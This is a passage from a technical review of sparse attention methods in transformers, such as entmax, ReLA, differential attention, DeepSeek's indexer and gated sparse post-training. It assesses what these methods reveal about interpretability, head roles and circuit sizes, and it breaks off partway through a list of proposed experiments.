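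Fernandes and colleagues compared normalisers for the head coefficients on a task in which the teacher rates the quality of translations. The figures are correlations between the student's and the teacher's ratings, which were 0.772 without explanations:

| Normaliser for the heads | Learned explainer | Plain average of all heads |
|---|---|---|
| Sparsemax | 0.863 | 0.819 |
| None | 0.800 | 0.778 |
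| Softmax | 0.744 | 0.735 |
| 1.5-entmax | 0.716 | 0.715 |

Sparsemax worked best, but exact zeros can't be the whole reason, because 1.5-entmax can also produce them and did worst. In the last column, the teacher uses a fixed plain average, but the student still learns coefficients for its own heads with the same normaliser. At least part of sparsemax's advantage may therefore come from making explanations easier for the student to match, rather than from making them better.

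The learned maps also looked more plausible to people. On film reviews in which annotators had highlighted words, the learned map ranked a highlighted word above an unhighlighted one 73% of the time, compared with 68% for the plain average. Three volunteers, who did not know which method was which, ranked four explanations of an image classifier by how closely each matched the volunteers' own reasoning. The learned map came first and the plain average second. Neither test compared sparsemax with softmax for weighting the heads, so the results support learning which heads to use but do not show whether sparsity helps.

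### Comparison with human attention

When attention is applied to an image, sparsemax may select only scattered patches, even though an object covers many adjacent ones. *Sparse and Structured Visual Attention* (Martins, Niculae and colleagues, 2020) therefore introduced TVmax, a two-dimensional version of fusedmax that encourages neighbouring patches to have equal weights, and used it in a model that answers questions about images.

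As a reference, they used data from people who had to unblur the parts of a picture that they needed to answer a question. This records deliberate choices rather than eye movements. A higher rank correlation or a lower divergence means closer agreement with people:

| Normaliser | Rank correlation | Divergence | Accuracy of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.33 | 0.64 | 70.56% |
| Sparsemax | 0.32 | 0.66 | 70.40% |
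| TVmax | 0.37 | 0.62 | 70.70% |

Plain sparsemax matched human attention slightly less closely than softmax did. Ties may explain part of this difference, since patches with zero weight can't be ranked against each other. TVmax matched human attention slightly more closely than softmax, which suggests that the improvement came from selecting connected regions rather than from zeros alone. Martins and colleagues interpret closer agreement as a sign of better interpretability, although it measures plausibility rather than faithfulness.

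*Sparse Attention for Dense Open-Vocabulary Prediction in CLIP* (2026) tested entmax in CLIP, a model that matches images with text, on the task of labelling every region of an image. The study involved no human readers. Entmax improved the labels, but removing the same number of attention weights at random, as a control, did not. Lowering the temperature of softmax also helped, but less than entmax. The benefit therefore depended on which weights became zero, not only on how many did or on sharper attention.

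Recent tests with people are scarce. *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (2025), a review of explainability in attention models that combine text, images and other inputs, found only three publications with human evaluations. In *User Perception of Attention Visualizations* (2025), medical experts classified research articles by study design with the help of XLNet, a softmax transformer. The model was accurate, but the experts did not find its attention weights particularly helpful, and their view of the weights varied significantly with how they were displayed. Because sparse weights also look different from dense ones, a future comparison of normalisers would need to use the same display format for both.

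### Why readers can succeed when correlations are weak

Attention did well in the guessing game, although in similar classifiers it often correlated only weakly with word importance, and Meister and colleagues found no consistent gain from sparsity. Good guesses and weak correlations can both occur because a correlation test measures whether attention ranks all the words by their effect on the output. A reader of a film review may need only one telling word to choose between "positive" and "negative".

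Suppose a review contains four words of praise, and a classifier outputs "positive" with full confidence if it finds at least one. Removing any single word leaves the output unchanged, so every word has a leave-one-out importance of zero. If attention puts all its weight on one of the four, "great", a reader who sees that word will guess the output correctly, but the weights can't correlate with importance scores that are all zero. The reader also learns nothing about the other three words or the classifier's rule.

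A message can also leave out the context that the encoder has added to a word's vector. One of Treviso and Martins' examples is a negative review that praises the actors in a remake and calls an earlier film excellent. The sparsemax classifier correctly labelled the review negative. The words it gave nonzero attention included "excellent" twice, along with "barely", "decent" and "nice", and the machine reader predicted "positive". The classifier's vectors at those positions could reflect the surrounding sentences, but the reader received only the words.

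These cases support Jacovi and Goldberg's warning against treating readers' success as a test of faithfulness. According to *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), faithfulness scores cannot replace tests with readers either, because no measure of faithfulness predicted when highlighting parts of an image would be useful to people.

Treviso and Martins trained an explainer and a machine reader together, and showed that the reader can guess a classifier's decisions correctly without being given a good explanation of them. The explainer was a separate network, and they varied how often it had access to the classifier's decision during training. When it always had access, the reader guessed 99.9% of the IMDb decisions correctly, but the explainer used a much less varied set of words than the other methods did. It could succeed by choosing a typical positive or negative word to signal the decision.

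For the human test, they limited this access to 20% of cases by the end of training and barred common function words from the messages. On film reviews, people then guessed 96.75% of the decisions correctly from an average of 2.7 words, far better than with any attention map. On SNLI, the machine reader guessed 93.5% correctly and people only 58%. The annotators said they were unsure in 65% of the SNLI cases, so the machine reader had probably learned associations that people could not recognise.

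## What is seen in models trained or deployed with sparse attention

Most of the classifiers described so far have a single attention layer. A transformer has many heads, and some may need dense weights while others need only a few tokens. Correia and colleagues gave each head of a translation model its own learned α, so that training determined how sparse each head became. They then examined which heads became sparse and whether those heads were easier to interpret.

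### Translation models with a learned alpha

These models have three kinds of attention. In the encoder, the words of the source sentence attend to one another. In the decoder, each word of the translation attends to the earlier words of the translation. In context attention, each word of the translation attends to the words of the source sentence.

After training on English–German, the α values of the encoder heads formed two groups, one near 2 (sparsemax) and one between 1 (softmax) and 1.5. The values for decoder attention formed a single group, as did those for context attention. The random starting value did not determine a head's final α. One encoder head's α fell to about 1.3 and then rose to almost 2, which made the head one of the sparsest in the model.

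Because α alone does not determine sparsity, Correia and colleagues also measured density, the share of tokens with a nonzero weight. When α was fixed at 1.5, heads tended to be sparse in all three kinds of attention. When α was learned, a distinct group of heads was fully dense, while many encoder heads were extremely sparse. Heads within a layer also differed more from one another, and the last layers were denser on average than the first. Correia and colleagues conclude that entirely sparse transformers may be suboptimal. They suggest that the decoder's weights are denser because it can use only the earlier words, so each zero may do more harm.

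The translation scores (BLEU, where higher is better) were close:

| Normaliser | German–English | Japanese–English | Romanian–English | English–German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 29.79 | 21.57 | 32.70 | 26.02 |
| 1.5-entmax | 29.83 | 22.13 | 33.10 | 25.89 |
| Learned alpha | 29.90 | 21.74 | 32.89 | 26.93 |

No sparse result differs from softmax by more than 0.6 points, except for the gain from learned α values on English–German. Training ran at 90% of softmax's speed with a fixed α and at 75% with learned values.

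Both sparse versions had more diverse heads than the softmax version, as measured by Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when all the heads in a layer give the same weights and can reach 1 when their weights differ. Part of the increase may come from the measure itself. Suppose two heads each score the same two tokens, and each scores a different token higher by 1.39. Softmax gives each head weights of 0.8 and 0.2, for a divergence of 0.28. From the same scores, 1.5-entmax gives weights of 0.93 and 0.07, which raises the divergence to 0.62.

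Correia and colleagues also identified heads with clear roles:

| Role and measure | Softmax | 1.5-entmax | Learned alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attending to the previous token: median weight on it | 93.5% (three heads) | 94.4% (three heads) | 95.9% (four heads) |
| Joining the pieces of a split word: scores above 80% | None | 83.3%, 85.6% | 88.5%, 89.8% |
| Attending from a question word to the question mark: average weight | 98.5% | 97.0% | 99.5% |

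The word-joining score is the largest share of weight that any piece of a split or hyphenated word gives to its other pieces. The word-joining role is the best evidence that sparse attention reveals something new, since no softmax head scored above 80% on it. Softmax heads filled the other two roles almost as clearly. The question-mark head in the adaptive model had an α of only 1.05, so a head can have a recognisable role even when its weights are dense.

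These descriptions come from the attention weights alone. Correia and colleagues did not switch off the heads to test whether translation depended on them, and they say their analysis concerns how heads behave rather than why the model makes a prediction.

A sparse normaliser may also interfere with a head's role. *Understanding Multi-Head Attention in Abstractive Summarization* (2019) reports that specialised softmax heads put considerable weight on unrelated tokens, and tries sparsemax in the encoder as a remedy. It also tests a version that exempts a "copy head" in the top layer, on the suspicion that sparsemax interfered with this head.

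### Heads that switch off

The weights in an entmax head must sum to one, so they cannot all be zero. Zhang, Titov and Sennrich (2021) removed this constraint from a translation model in *Sparse Attention with Linear Units* by using ReLU attention. Their version, rectified linear attention (ReLA), uses the positive scores as weights without dividing them by the number of tokens. Training failed with this change alone, but succeeded once they also divided the joined output of all the heads by its root mean square, a measure of its typical size, and added a learned gate or a special initialisation.

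Average BLEU over five translation tasks was 26.7 for both softmax and gated ReLA, 26.8 for 1.5-entmax and 26.3 for sparsemax. In the same code, ReLA trained at 93% of softmax's speed, while sparsemax and 1.5-entmax trained at about 27%. Zhang and colleagues note that other software runs entmax faster.

The effect of ReLA depended on where it was used. On English–German, models with ReLA in only the decoder or only the context attention scored 27.0, slightly above softmax's 26.9, but a model with ReLA in only the encoder scored 26.3. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the encoder needs denser attention, and say this is consistent with Correia and colleagues' findings. The agreement is partial, because Correia and colleagues found their sparsest heads in the encoder and thought that the decoder preferred denser weights. Both results could be right if an encoder needs some dense heads among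 many sparse ones.

Some ReLA heads gave no weight to any token for many of their queries, and for certain heads, how often this happened indicated the quality of a sentence pair. ReLA's context attention also matched source words to their translations more accurately than softmax, sparsemax or entmax did. This shows that the weights fall where a person would expect, which makes them more plausible but not necessarily more faithful.

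A head with an empty row copies nothing, but it can still affect the other heads, because ReLA rescales the heads' joined output. If all of a layer's heads had outputs of the same size and half of them switch off, the rescaling multiplies the remaining outputs by about 1.4, before any gate is applied. The size of a head's contribution therefore can't be determined from its attention weights alone.

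### Differential attention and negative weights

The *Differential Transformer* (2024) gives each head two softmax maps and subtracts one from the other:

weights = softmax(scores₁) − λ softmax(scores₂)

Here λ is a learned number. The idea resembles noise-cancelling headphones, since whatever the two maps have in common tends to disappear. Take the earlier four tokens, a second map with equal weights, and λ = 0.3:

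| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First map | 0.549 | 0.333 | 0.091 | 0.027 |
| Second map | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Difference | 0.474 | 0.258 | 0.016 | −0.048 |

C's weight is now close to zero, but it would be exactly zero only if its weight in the first map happened to equal λ times its weight in the second. D's weight is negative, so the head subtracts D's value vector from its output.

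According to the paper, the subtraction promotes sparse attention patterns. The evidence is a test in which a model must find an answer hidden in a long text. When the answer was at the last position tested, the model with subtraction put 0.40 of its attention on the answer and 0.01 on irrelevant text, compared with 0.09 and 0.49 for an ordinary transformer. When the text contained six hidden facts and the model had to find two, accuracy was 85% with subtraction and 55% without it.

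A later analysis, *Understanding Differential Transformer Unchains Pretrained Self-Attentions* (Kong, Jang and Kwak, 2025), did not find sparse heads. The original model's weights were not public, so the researchers trained their own. Outside the lowest layers, their model had fewer near-zero attention weights than an ordinary transformer, and its attention was more spread out. A substantial fraction of the attention weights were negative. The two attention maps did agree more about unimportant tokens than about important ones, as the noise-cancelling account predicts.

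The two papers measured different things. A head can put much more weight on one answer and still give small positive or negative weights to many other tokens. Kong and colleagues illustrate negative weights with sentences in which the model must name the person who receives something. Softmax gave the irrelevant subject a high weight, whereas differential attention gave it a negative one. If a map showed only positive weights, that subject would look ignored, although the head was subtracting its value vector.

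Kong and colleagues also found that heads were less redundant and more equal in importance. Less redundancy makes it easier to give each head its own description, but more equal importance means that fewer heads can be left out of an explanation.

Ordinary heads can produce a similar subtraction together. *Induction Head Origins of SLAM-ASR Speech Recognition Models* (2026) describes pairs of heads that attend to the same sounds but write their outputs in opposite directions. Each pair closely approximates a single head whose weights are the difference between the two maps. Either map alone would show strong attention to sounds whose contributions largely cancel. Setting some attention weights to exactly zero would not prevent this wherever both heads still attend to the same positions.

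### A close look at softmax heads

Luger and colleagues built HeadVis to study attention heads in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The tool displays a head's attention across a large sample of text, together with the pairs of learned features that raise each score. Their work shows that some parts of interpreting a head remain difficult even when its strongest weights are easy to see.

One early head had three unrelated behaviours. It connected the two parts of a year, such as "1" and "776", and the pieces of a long word, such as "interpret" and "ability". It also attended from one line break to an earlier one, which helped the model track line width. Researchers had previously studied only the line-break behaviour. The head's queries, keys and outputs formed a separate cluster for each behaviour, which supports treating them as distinct. By trying one year after another in the same prompt,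 Luger and colleagues found that the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. This limit was not apparent from the attention patterns or the feature pairs.

A later head was much harder to describe. Its examples included many places and people, but it attended from "Knicks" to the basketball player Jason Kidd and not from "Nets", the team he is best known for. Luger and colleagues suspected that it attended between items that did *not* belong together. They wrote 185 sentences, each listing five cities as belonging to one country when one of them was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the country token attended more to the foreign city than to any of the country's own cities.

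This effect comes from the head's query and key matrices. In the residual stream, a country and its own cities have slightly similar vectors, with an average cosine similarity of 0.17. After the head's matrices transform them, the country's query has an average similarity of −0.47 with its own cities' keys and near zero with foreign cities' keys, so its own cities get lower scores than foreign ones.

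In ordinary text, the rule was hard to see. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the word "a" in a phrase about a good laugh, with a weight of 0.87. An earlier head had attended from that "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit, and had written features related to Zambia at the position of "a", which the later head then read. When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08. With the names of 51 other African countries, the median weight was 0.27.

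### Which of these difficulties exact zeros would remove

These heads use softmax, and a sparse version of the model might learn different heads. We can still work out what exact zeros would change if a head kept the same behaviour.

Exact zeros would remove the small weights around a head's main target. In the city sentences, an entmax head might give all of its weight to the foreign city, which would make the rule look cleaner. But the pattern was already clear under softmax once Luger and colleagues had written the right sentences. The hard part was thinking of the rule, and exact zeros would not have helped with that.

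With sparse attention, the head with three behaviours would still have all three, but it would attend to fewer tokens in each. Its limit at 1986 might be easier to notice if the weight fell to exactly zero at 1987, but only for someone who tested both years.

The weight on "a" would also remain just as puzzling, since it was already 0.87 and removing the other weights would add little. The zeros could help with the next step, finding out how Zambian features had reached "a". Luger and colleagues did this by ranking all the heads by their attention from "a" to "chikumbuso". In a sparse model, any head with a zero weight between those two positions could not have copied the features directly, which might leave only a few candidates. Researchers would still need to analyse what the remaining heads wrote.

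Zeros would also reduce, but not remove, the problem of competition between tokens, as in the earlier example of a head that attends to "not" if it is present and otherwise to the verb. Luger and colleagues have examined only one pair of tokens at a time, so they cannot detect such a rule. With entmax, the threshold depends only on the tokens in the support, so there are fewer competitors to study. A reader would still have to change the text to learn which token the head attends to when its preferred token is absent.

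### DeepSeek Sparse Attention

Most large deployed models with sparse attention use a different kind, top-k selection, because their developers wanted to process long texts with less computation. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes the most influential version, DeepSeek Sparse Attention (DSA).

DSA adds a small component to the attention layer called the lightning indexer. For the current token, the indexer gives each earlier token a score:

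I = Σⱼ wⱼ · max(0, qⱼ·k)

The indexer has several small heads. Each head j computes a query qⱼ and a factor wⱼ from the current token, and all the indexer heads share one key k for each earlier token. The model keeps the 2,048 tokens with the highest index scores. The main attention heads then compute their own scores for those tokens and apply softmax to those scores only. *Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) gives the formula for this softmax.

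In a text of 128,000 tokens, about 98.4% of the attention weights at the last position are exactly zero. The other 2,048 are all positive, as in ordinary softmax attention. All the main heads in a layer use the same selected tokens, so the zeros do not distinguish one head from another. If the text has 2,048 tokens or fewer, the indexer selects every token and attention is fully dense.

Entmax gives a token zero weight when the head's own score for it is too low, whereas DSA does so when the indexer ranks it too low, in which case the head never computes a score for it. Suppose the model keeps only two of the four tokens in the running example, and the indexer ranks A and C highest. Softmax then gives A a weight of 0.858 and C a weight of 0.142. B gets zero, although the head would have scored it at 1.5, well above C's 0.2.

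### How the indexer learns

DeepSeek added DSA to an existing model with dense attention, DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, and trained it in two stages. In the first stage, it kept attention dense and trained only the indexer. For each token, it summed the attention weights across all the main heads and rescaled the totals to sum to one. It then trained the indexer to match this distribution by minimising the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two. This stage took 1,000 steps and 2.1 billion tokens.

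In the second stage, DeepSeek turned on token selection and trained the whole model on 943.7 billion tokens. The main model learned only from predicting the next token. The indexer still learned only from the attention weights, now restricted to the tokens it had selected.

The indexer therefore learns which tokens receive attention, not which tokens improve the prediction. A token with a large attention weight doesn't always contribute much to the output, and this mismatch carries over to the indexer's selection. For example, the indexer is trained to select an attention sink even when the sink's value vector is short and adds little to the output.

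Combining the heads can preserve a token that only one head attends to. Suppose one head in a layer of 100 gives a token a weight of 0.05 and the others give it none. The token's average weight is then 0.0005. The averages add up to one, so at most 2,000 tokens can have an average that high. An indexer that copied the combined map perfectly would therefore include this token among the 2,048 tokens it selects.

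The real indexer is only an approximation. If it misses a useful token during the second stage, that token is left out of the set it trains on for that query, so training cannot directly correct the omission. Sparsemax similarly gives no gradient to tokens outside its support. In both cases, training on other queries can still bring the token back.

DeepSeek reports that sparse attention did not noticeably harm the model. The experimental version, V3.2-Exp, performed similarly to V3.1-Terminus on standard benchmarks, and users rated the two about equally in blind comparisons on the Chatbot Arena website. V3.2-Exp scored four points higher on an independent test of reasoning over long texts.

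### A second mechanism to interpret

An explanation of a DSA model has to cover both the indexer's selection and the main heads' weights. The feature method of Kamath and colleagues splits a main head's score into pairs of features, but it does not explain why the indexer selected a token. A similar method should work for the indexer, because its activation function leaves positive products unchanged and sets the others to zero, so each positive product can be split into feature pairs. But selection also depends on how a token's score compares with the 2,048th highest, so explaining that token's score alone does not fully explain why it was selected.

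The indexer also affects experiments that change part of the model. *AttentionIndex* (2026) notes that the indexer's queries and keys are separate from those of the main attention. Replacing only a main head's key therefore leaves the selection in that layer unchanged, but changing the residual stream that enters the layer may change both the selection and the attention weights. Gradients don't capture changes in the selection, because a small change in an index score has no effect unless it causes one token to displace another. A gradient measure could therefore give an omitted token no importance in that layer even if a slightly higher index score would have caused it to be selected.

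### How far top-k selection has spread

DSA began in an experimental model in September 2025. Zan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LongCat Sparse Attention*, report that DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-5 use it. Their employer, the delivery company Meituan, uses a variant in LongCat-2.0, which has 1.6 trillion parameters and can process up to a million tokens. MiniMax's models, described earlier, select blocks of tokens in a related way. By comparison, the largest entmax language models discussed here have a billion parameters.

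The zeros are harder to interpret in newer designs. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) reports that in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 21 of the 41 layers with global attention use an indexer that selects 512 entries. The other 20 read a compressed memory with one entry for every 128 positions. A large weight on one of these 128-position entries identifies a stretch of text rather than a word.

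Zan and colleagues changed DSA because the indexer itself becomes slow. It must still score every earlier token, and at about a million tokens it accounted for 90% of a layer's running time. They made three changes, each of which adds another reason why a token may have zero weight:

- Part of the selection always goes to the first tokens and the most recent ones, whatever they contain. This leaves fewer places for tokens that the indexer chooses.
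- Neighbouring layers share one selection, so a layer may omit a token because of an indexer in an earlier layer.
- The indexer first compares whole pages of text and scores single tokens only in the best pages. It can therefore miss a relevant token on a page that looks unpromising.

*AttentionIndex* replaces the full scoring with a faster approximate search. It measures success by recall, the share of the true top k that the search finds. When recall is below 100%, some tokens have zero weight only because the search missed them.

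### What the indexer selects

Levy (2026) recorded an indexer's choices token by token in *Dynamic Sparse Attention*. He added indexers to four of Meta's Llama 3 models and trained only the indexers. The models then continued 50 texts of 500 to 1,500 tokens, with the indexers set to select 64, 128 or 256 tokens.

On average, 55% of the tokens the indexer selected at each step were new, and a token stayed in a layer's selection for fewer than two steps. Most selected tokens were recent, but some came from far back in the text. Levy also trained a predictor to guess the next selection from the model's earlier internal states, and it did only slightly better than repeating the previous selection. Explaining what the indexer selected at one step may therefore be of little help in explaining what it selects at the next.

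Selections in neighbouring layers shared 36% of their tokens. This figure is hard to judge because selections from short texts overlap heavily by chance. Two random selections of 128 tokens from 1,000 would share about 13%, and two of 256 from 700 would share about 37%. Levy wanted to reduce delays in reading from memory, so he did not study what kinds of words the indexer chose or whether the model needed them. His indexers also differ from DeepSeek's because he trained them partly to preserve the model's predictions.

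Other work has tested whether each layer needs its own selection. *IndexCache* (2026) proposes reusing one layer's selection in other layers, and *Multi-layer Indexer* (2026) tests this on DeepSeek-V3.2. When a quarter of the indexers were kept, scores on three long-text benchmarks fell by 0.3, 0.9 and 1.6 points, which is within the margin of error. When one in 32 was kept, they fell by 2.7, 8.6 and 29.8 points.

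Moderate reuse therefore does little harm. Either neighbouring layers in DeepSeek-V3.2 select much the same tokens, unlike those in Levy's models, or a layer can work almost as well with a different selection. We cannot tell which from the benchmark scores. If the second explanation is correct, the fact that a token was selected shows that the heads could read it, but not that the model needed it.

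## Experiments on circuits in models with sparsified attention

To learn whether a model needs a connection between two tokens, researchers have to remove it and check whether the output changes. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* describes such experiments on the language models GPT-2 and OLMo-7B. To make each model easier to interpret, rather than faster, the researchers first trained it further until it used less than half a percent of its attention edges, the direct connections from one token to another in one head. They then compared the circuits in this sparse version with those in the original.

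### Closing gates while holding the loss

The sparse versions use the binary gates described earlier, which set some softmax weights to zero without rescaling the rest. A penalty on the softmax weights themselves would make them small but never zero, so information could still pass.

The probability that a gate opens depends on the unscaled dot product of query and key. GPT-2 divides this product by 8 to get the score, so the scores of 2.0, 1.5, 0.2 and −1.0 in the four-token example correspond to dot products of 16, 12, 1.6 and −8. The gates of A and B almost always open, C's opens with a probability of 0.83, and D's with a probability of 0.0003.

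Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the softmax weights, but it can determine whether a gated head has any effect. If all four scores fall by 3, for example, A's gate opens with a probability of only 0.0003 and the others open even more rarely, so the head's output is almost always zero. Gated weights need not add up to one, so a head can switch off without an attention sink.

Training combines the penalty on open gates and the limit on the prediction loss in a single objective, which it minimises over the model's parameters and maximises over λ:

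Σ E|A| + λ(L − τ)

Here E|A| is the expected number of open gates in a layer, L is the prediction loss and τ is its target. The positive Lagrange multiplier λ sets how much the loss counts. It rises when the loss is above the target, so that training concentrates on prediction, and falls when the loss is below the target, so that training closes more gates. When the loss of OLMo-7B jumped at around step 100,000, for example, the pressure to close gates eased until the model had recovered. The researchers also added a term that keeps the predictions close to those of the original model.

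In the small model that adds two-digit numbers, a reader can easily see when there is nothing to carry, because the connection to the carry stays closed. Softmax and entmax weights must sum to one, so a head using either would still have to attend to something, and a reader would have to work out that this attention meant nothing. The addition model used a penalty of fixed strength instead of an adjustable λ.

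But a closed gate guarantees less than a zero from entmax, because the softmax denominator still includes the token. Suppose only the gates of A and C are open, with weights of 0.549 and 0.091. Hiding B from the head raises these weights to 0.823 and 0.136, even though B's gate was closed. Under entmax, hiding a token with zero weight changes nothing. A missing edge in a gated model therefore rules out copying along that edge, but even a word with no open route to the output can still affect it by lowering the weights of other words.

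### How sparse the models became

The researchers retrained all 124 million parameters of GPT-2 for a week on a single graphics processor. For OLMo-7B, they spent two weeks training a smaller set of added parameters that adjust the attention and feed-forward matrices. They also made a sparse version of Meta's Llama 3.2 1B as a preliminary test on longer texts.

| | GPT-2 | OLMo-7B | Llama 3.2 1B |
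|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per training text | 64 | 512 | 8,192 |
| Loss of the original model | 3.48 | 2.25 | not given |
| Target loss | 3.50 | 2.29 | not given |
| Edges left open | 0.22% | 0.44% | about 0.4% |
| Open edges per query in each head | 0.07 | 1.1 | 16 |

The figures in the last row are correct if the percentages count only the pairs that the causal mask permits. If the percentages count all pairs, these figures double.

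GPT-2 and OLMo-7B both finished within 0.01 of their target losses. These targets allowed perplexity to be about 2% higher than the original for GPT-2 and 4% higher for OLMo-7B, so sparsity made the models' predictions slightly worse. OLMo-7B largely kept its scores on standard benchmarks. The sparse Llama model found a hidden sentence in a long text 91.9% of the time, compared with 91.8% for the dense version, and a hidden passkey 92.2% of the time, compared with 92.5%.

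Similar percentages of open edges can leave very different numbers of edges to inspect. For a text of 64 tokens, GPT-2's 144 heads have about 660 open edges, few enough for a patient person to inspect. For a text of 512 tokens, OLMo-7B's 1,024 heads have about 590,000 open edges. In the Llama model, each query has about 16 open edges in each head, so its attention rows are no longer nearly empty. The researchers did not look for circuits in that model.

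The gates also removed most of GPT-2's attention sinks. The original model gives the beginning marker a large share of its attention in all the later layers, whereas the sparse version attends to it mainly in the first three layers and hardly at all from the sixth on. This fits the argument that heads need sinks because softmax weights must add up to one.

The result does not prove that argument, however, because the penalty would discourage sinks whatever their purpose. A complete sink needs one open edge per query, and the sparse GPT-2 has only 0.07 per head on average. The result does show that GPT-2 can predict text almost as well without most of its sinks, at least in texts of 64 tokens. Such texts are too short to test Barbero and colleagues' idea that sinks prevent excessive mixing in long ones.

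### Finding a circuit by patching

The experiments used pairs of prompts to search for circuits. In one task, the prompt "The demonstrations lasted from the year 1363 to 13" should be completed with a number above 63. A corrupted version replaces 1363 with 1301, so many more numbers are acceptable. Activation patching then gave each head an importance score based on how much the model's preference for correct answers changed.

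They then kept only the k highest-scoring heads and froze the others, raising k until the model recovered at least 90% of its original preference. They repeated the procedure for individual edges.

The most striking example is a copying task in which the prompt repeats a string of letters but omits the last letter the second time, and the model must supply it. The original GPT-2 needed 61 heads for this, and the sparse version needed 9. Induction heads do most of the copying. They find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. In the sparse version, each token in these heads attends to a single earlier position at a fixed distance, and the pattern is easy to recognise.

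GPT-2 was also tested on the task with years and on completing "Then, Mary and John went to the park. Mary gave a ball to" with "John". OLMo-7B was tested on longer versions of the task with names and on filling in an argument's name in the documentation of a Python function. Averaged over 20 prompts per task, the sparse circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer edges. The copying task's ratio of 6.8 for heads is higher than any of these averages for heads, but it comes from one prompt.

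Sparse training left GPT-2 with about 450 times fewer edges in total, and OLMo-7B with about 230 times fewer. The circuits shrank by a factor of at most 97, so they take up a larger share of the edges that remain. A reader still has fewer edges to examine, but the smaller count does not show that each task uses a smaller part of the network.

Comparing heads is fairer, because both versions have the same number of them. Some heads in the sparse GPT-2 are almost entirely inactive on a given prompt. Every softmax head adds something to the residual stream, but a head with no open gate adds nothing, so a reader can safely leave it out.

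### How the search affects the count

Keeping the top k heads gives a circuit that is large enough, but not necessarily the smallest one. Heads that can compensate for one another may all score low, like redundant words in leave-one-out tests. A head that does the same thing on both versions of a prompt, such as locating the right position, also scores near zero, so the search includes it only after many less useful heads.

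*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, an OpenAI study that made parameters rather than attention weights sparse, found much smaller circuits by training a mask to decide which parts to keep than by ranking parts with an attribution score. A trained mask might also find a circuit of far fewer than 61 heads in the original GPT-2. The ratio of 61 to 9 would then partly measure how well simple ranking suits each version of the model. Circuits that are easier to find are useful to an interpreter, but they don't necessarily reflect a simpler computation.

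How the researchers froze heads raises another doubt. For each model, they tried setting the frozen heads' activations to zero and to an average value, and reported whichever gave the smaller circuit. Suppose the original model needed 61 heads by one method and 65 by the other, and the sparse version needed 9 and 30. The reported ratio would be 6.8, while the other method would give 2.2. The same selection rule applies to both models, but it favours the one whose results vary more between the two methods. Publishing both sets of numbers would remove the doubt.

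The main results rank heads separately for each prompt, which could produce circuits that fit only that prompt. In an appendix check that averaged the heads' scores over all the prompts for a task, the sparse versions still tended to have smaller circuits.

### Following one feature to the answer

Attribution graphs provide a finer test, because they trace learned features instead of whole heads. The researchers trained cross-layer transcoders for both versions of GPT-2. A transcoder approximates the output of the feed-forward networks as a sum of a small number of features. An influence of one feature on another at a later position has to pass through attention heads, and the researchers measured how much of it each head carried:

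share of head h = total effect − effect with head h blocked

They did the same for each key-query pair within a head. Averaged over ten graphs, the sparse version needed 16.1 times fewer pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads to account for 90% of an influence. A pair with a closed gate contributes exactly zero, so its share need not be computed. The time to compute one graph fell from several hours to several minutes.

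The factor of 16.1 is again much smaller than the drop in open edges. Most of the original model's key-query pairs must already have carried very little, so a list of its strongest pairs would also have left out most of them. The zeros make it possible to leave those pairs out without computing them all first.

The researchers closely examined the graph for the prompt `The opposite of "large" is "`, which the sparse GPT-2 completes with "small". Pruning reduced the graph from 459 features to 82, most of which the researchers sorted into four groups, concerned with opposites, size, text in brackets, and the answer itself. Five heads carried 80% of the effect of the size features on the answer, all by moving information directly from "large" to the last position. In the original model, the same share of the effect passed through more than forty heads.

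They then asked why the five heads attended to "large", using a method similar to that of Kamath and colleagues. The main query-side features were for text in brackets, at the last position. The main key-side features were for opposites and for size. According to this account, the heads attend to "large" because it is a word about size in a question about opposites, and the heads' value and output matrices turn it into "small".

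The account is plausible and short enough for a person to check, but its labels depend on judgement. The examples printed for the bracket features are passages inside quotation marks, which suits a prompt that ends with an opening quotation mark. One feature in the group for opposites responds to the word "wider" in every example shown. It belongs there only because the researchers define the group as covering comparison as well as opposition.

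The evidence for the account also consists of linear effects calculated with the attention weights fixed. The researchers conclude that the heads "implement the routing step", but switching off the five heads, or replacing the size features with temperature features, would test this more directly. Kamath and colleagues made similar interventions in their case studies.

### A different model, not a clearer view of the old one

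The circuits describe the sparse version, which differs from the original by more than the removal of unimportant edges. On the tasks with names and years, 40 to 50% of the most important heads were the same in both versions of GPT-2. Whether this overlap exceeds chance depends on how many heads the researchers compared. Two random selections of 20 heads from 144 would share about 14%, and two random selections of 60 would share about 42%.

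The edge overlap was only 5 to 10%, compared with 2 to 5% for randomly matched heads. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* treats these differences as expected, since the method is meant to reorganise the computation. That is reasonable if someone deploys the sparse version, but a company that wants to explain a model already in use learns little from a circuit in its retrained copy.

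The reorganisation may also have moved complexity into the feed-forward networks. Training could change these networks too, and the penalty counts only attention edges. The reported circuit sizes count heads and attention edges, so they would not include any computation that moved into the feed-forward networks.

Barez and colleagues describe a similar workaround in an earlier attempt to make neurons easier to interpret. The method made neurons compete, so that a strongly active neuron suppressed the rest. As a result, more neurons each represented a single concept. But the suppressed neurons still carried mixtures of many features at low strength, and a later normalisation step amplified these weak signals again, which defeated the purpose of the constraint.

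A sparse-attention model could do something similar by packing more information into each vector it moves. In the sparse GPT-2, a token has on average about 0.86 open edges per layer across the 12 heads. With the residual stream included, that allows around 1,700 routes back from one position over 12 layers. Real routes overlap, but there are enough for the last vector to combine information from most of a 64-token text. Meister and colleagues' objection that relying on few internal vectors does not necessarily mean relying on few words therefore still applies.

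Some published evidence weighs against a large shift. The transcoders scored above 80% at reproducing the feed-forward networks in both versions, so the features in the sparse model were not drastically harder to extract. This is a weak test, because two models can pass the same threshold with very different numbers of active features.

Several experiments could settle the matter:

- Switching off feed-forward layers in both versions would show whether the sparse one depends on them more.
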